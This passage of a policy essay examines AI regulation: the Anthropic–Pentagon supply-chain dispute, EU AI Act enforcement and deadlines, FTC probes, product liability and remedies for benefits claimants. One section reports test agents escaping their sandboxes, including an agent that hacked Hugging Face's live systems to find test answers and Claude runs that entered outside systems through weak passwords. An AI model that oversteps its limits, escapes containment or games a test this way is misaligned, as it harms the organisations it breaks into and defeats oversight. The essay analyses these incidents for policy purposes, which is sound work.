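These bodies can share the work. Parliament could forbid any AI system to stop a benefit before a person has judged the claim, and a regulator could check that offices comply. The office would choose its grades within that limit, and Ms Weber could further narrow the assistant's access on a particular claim. Each could tighten the limits it inherits but not loosen them. This arrangement is harder to maintain when a developer wants tighter limits than a government will accept.

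### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence contracts. The label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems.

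Two courts have ruled on designations made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

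The majority's reasoning could apply to any developer that updates its models, since each update can change how a model behaves. Anthropic differed from other suppliers mainly by insisting on limits. Defenders of the designation can argue that a supplier with declared objections has both the means and a motive to interfere. Critics can reply that the Pentagon could run a fixed copy of the model on its own computers or buy from another supplier, without calling the company a threat.

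The best argument for the government's position is that elected officials, unlike companies, answer to voters for how the military acts. Lazar's view that public authorities should have decided how contact-tracing apps worked supports this argument. However, a company that refuses to sell for certain purposes does not stop the government from pursuing those purposes with another supplier. Its refusal amounts to governing only if no good alternative exists or if all the leading developers impose the same terms.

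Congress could settle the matter by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. Without such a law, protection for people under surveillance depends on contract talks they have no part in.

### The European Commission's new powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission direct authority over general-purpose models, which companies use to build chatbots, agents and products such as the benefits assistant. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of human control.

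The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require safety measures, restrict or recall the model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes informal technical talks as the first choice, with these powers to be used if needed.

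The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned the security, outside testing and monitoring of models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

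Staffing may limit what the European Commission's AI Office can do. Only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

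Which regulator oversees the benefits assistant depends on who developed the model inside it. The AI Office is responsible if the supplier also developed the model, and otherwise a national authority normally is, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For systems it supervises, the AI Office must present preliminary findings before it rules that a company has broken the law. It can then order changes and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

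### The postponed deadlines

In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Bans such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make fake intimate images of real people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
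| High-risk purposes, including benefits, hiring and credit | 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027 |
| High-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The installation date could therefore matter a lot to a claimant. If the office installs its assistant in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it has until August 2030 to meet requirements such as human oversight. A private bank in the same position might never have to meet them, because the final deadline covers only systems intended for public authorities. This gives both institutions reason to buy early and to put off redesigning a poor system.

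### Do the rules cover an agent that escapes from a test?

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. An agent found a previously unknown flaw, used it to reach the internet and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems through weak passwords or unprotected access points. Google reported a similar case in September.

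Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and this was still its position on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission has not found either company in breach.

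Some lawyers think that the AI Act doesn't apply to these cases. Their argument is short:

1. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service.
2. The agents broke into other systems while their developers were testing them.
3. So the Act doesn't cover the break-ins.

The second step is not enough if a developer was testing a model that it already sold. The argument is stronger for models that stay inside a company. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) points out that OpenAI found a research model for internal use had the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face break-in. But Andrš argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act.

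According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This makes practical sense, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whatever the model was doing beforehand. But it is open to challenge as a reading of the law, because affecting a market is different from putting a product on it.

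The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company would probably answer that the phrase refers to planned trials, and that it never meant to test its model on Hugging Face.

A better argument for the Commission is that the companies failed to assess risks properly while doing research. Bloomberg reports that officials may take this view. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that developers' duties begin with the large training run at the start of a model's life and last until its retirement. With this argument, the Commission wouldn't have to show that an escape counts as a sale, but it would still have to explain why the research exemption doesn't cover a model that nobody has sold. Courts may have to decide that question.

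A fine or recall may not prevent the next escape. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators clarify what they could require instead, such as cutting off internet access until the company solves the safety problem. Both companies have since restricted internet access in their tests, so the Commission could ask for evidence that these limits work.

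### Data protection orders and American consumer law

Europe's data protection authorities can act against a benefits office as well as an AI company. They can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and order it to stop using data. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month, until OpenAI added privacy information and a way for users to object to the use of their data.

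Fines work less well against governments. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. The money passed from one part of the state to another, and the parents received none of it. An order to stop using the data is likely to matter more to a public office than a fine.

The US has no general privacy law of this kind, so much of the enforcement falls to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC applied this test to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. A settlement in December 2023 banned the chain from using the technology for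 surveillance for five years. The case shows that consumer law can protect people who, like these shoppers, are affected by an AI system without using it.

In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and lead to changes in how it designs its models.

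The FTC made these demands to gather evidence and has not accused either company of breaking the law. A false public claim about safeguards would fit the ban on deception well, but it is less obvious that a law about harm to consumers covers a break-in at another company. The FTC could also pursue the benefits assistant's supplier for exaggerating the assistant's accuracy, but it generally has no authority over a government office's refusals.

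### Liability for damage

A regulator's fine goes to the state, so people who suffer damage need another way to get compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

AI's complexity could make even this very hard to prove, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect, or the defect's link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

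The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. The benefits assistant's manufacturer may therefore have to pay if the assistant corrupts a claimant's own files, but she cannot recover income under the directive if she loses it because the assistant wrongly recommended a refusal.

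Companies whose systems an agent has hacked have a similar problem, because the directive protects individuals and excludes property used only for business. A manufacturer can also avoid liability if it never put the product on the market. Another defence is that the product left its maker's control. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that when the product is an AI system, this raises the question of whether it is enough that the company did not want the accident, or whether authorities should examine what it did to prevent it.

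In such cases, people and companies depend on national negligence laws. The Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What an affected person can do

A claimant who thinks the office wrongly refused her claim needs to know that AI was involved, learn why it recommended a refusal, have someone reconsider the claim, and recover what she lost. European law gives her some help with each of these.

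| Remedy | What she can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The AI Act requires offices to tell people when a high-risk system helps decide about them | This duty is among the postponed ones |
| Explanation | GDPR rights for automated decisions, and Article 86 of the AI Act | Each covers only some decisions |
| Appeal | Ordinary appeals against benefits decisions | She may not know that the assistant made the mistake |
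| Compensation | Back payment after an appeal, and damages under the GDPR if the office broke its rules | She must prove both the breach and her loss |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output that have legal or similarly significant effects which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this right will have limited effect beside the older one in the GDPR.

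Article 86 differs from the GDPR right more than that criticism implies. The GDPR right depends on a decision being automated, whereas Article 86 also covers a refusal that Ms Weber signs after reading the assistant's recommendation. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so claimants probably can't use it until December 2027, and perhaps not until 2030 for a system the office already has.

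People can also complain to the authority that supervises the system, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains. The authority may then investigate the office or its supplier, but a complaint doesn't reopen a claim or restore a payment.

### A duty on an office is not a right for a claimant

North Carolina has written many rules about AI, but they leave a claimant with little to rely on. Gaikwad and colleagues read 49 policy documents from 19 American states, including 31 on North Carolina, and recorded whether each rule was binding and who could invoke it.

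North Carolina's agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems and notify people whom those systems may affect. But the policy that requires notice also rules out any enforceable right against the state. If an agency fails to tell a claimant about its AI, she can't object under the policy, though the agency's superiors can. A state plan of July 2026 recommends telling benefits applicants about AI by March 2027 and keeping a person responsible for the final decision. The researchers found no binding AI rule that lets a claimant demand notice, dispute the system's role or have its error corrected.

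She can still use North Carolina's ordinary benefits appeal, which goes from a county hearing to a state hearing and then to the courts. An appeal can correct a wrong refusal whether a person or a program caused it. However, someone who doesn't know that the office used AI has little reason to ask what the system got wrong. Her appeal may also fix only one decision while the same fault affects hundreds of other people.

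Gaikwad and colleagues warn of "legitimacy before protection", meaning that a public list of AI systems may create trust before people can challenge the systems. This resembles Green's worry about human oversight. Gaikwad and colleagues haven't shown that it has happened, and they interviewed advisory council members but no residents. Their study suggests some checks. For example, North Carolina plans a public feedback system for December 2026, which will help claimants only if it names an office that can correct mistakes.

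Colorado's new law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives consumers rights to notice, correction and human review, but only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights in court. This spares companies many lawsuits and lets one enforcer pursue a pattern of errors. But a person with a good case gets no help if the attorney general is busy or uninterested. Private lawsuits don't depend on the attorney general, though few benefits claimants can afford them.

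A refusal letter could help with notice, explanation and appeal. It would state that an AI assistant recommended the refusal, list the income figures the assistant relied on, and give the appeal deadline and the name of the official who can correct the figures. If the law also let a tribunal cancel a refusal whose letter omitted this information, the claimant would have grounds to challenge the refusal, and the office would have a reason to send complete letters.
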